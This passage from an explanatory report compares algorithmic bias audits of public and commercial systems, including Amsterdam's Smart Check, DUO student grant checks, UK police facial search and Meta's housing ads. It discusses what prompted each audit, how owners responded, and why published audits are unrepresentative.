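| System | Evidence the auditors had | Main response | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Check | Code, and test results from the city | City ended the project | Its own pilot, and political risk |
| Dutch student grants | Group totals from the statistics office | Apology, refunds and damages | Press reports, then audits and a court ruling |
| UK facial search | The software itself | Replacement algorithm and planned laws | Test results, and criticism after publication |
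| Meta's housing advertisements | Internal delivery records | Changes to delivery, with targets | Lawsuit |
| Estonian systems | Documents and interviews | Proposals for rules and a checklist | The audit |

Most of the precise findings required data that only the system's owner or another official body could supply, but outsiders started two of the cases. Journalists counted lawyers' clients in one, and researchers bought advertisements in the other. Both methods were inexpensive, and although neither could measure the full disparity, each gave someone with legal power a reason to investigate the system.

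Amsterdam was the only place where an audit led directly to the end of a system. Stopping was relatively easy there because the model had failed to reduce investigations as well as failing on fairness, and the city did not yet depend on it. British police depended on facial searches, and they went back to the old setting when a fairer one produced fewer leads. The findings became a public issue only when the government published the laboratory's results.

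In DUO's case, press reports, audits and a court ruling had different effects. The checks stopped as soon as the press reported on them, before anyone had measured the disparity. The audits then made the disparity hard to deny, and the court ruling gave the ministry a financial reason to repay everybody instead of waiting for thousands of separate claims. Information alone had not been enough, since the ministry acknowledges that it and DUO had not responded adequately to earlier warnings.

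### The audits that nobody publishes

These cases do not show how common discrimination is among public or commercial systems. Journalists pursue systems that have already attracted complaints, which makes published audits look worse than average. Owners are also more willing to open systems they are proud of to outside scrutiny, which makes published audits look better. Lighthouse Reports, which had fought for more than a year to get similar material in other investigations, concluded that Amsterdam was forthcoming because it had tried hard to be fair.

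Published private audits are even less representative. A vendor that commissions an audit can usually keep a bad result to itself, so nobody can estimate the number of unpublished failures from the published ones. The pymetrics and Upstart findings became public because the parties had agreed beforehand to publish them.

Many system owners have no audit results to release because they never tested for bias. The city of Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its welfare-fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. Lighthouse Reports later found that Rotterdam's model was biased against women, parents and people who were not native Dutch speakers.
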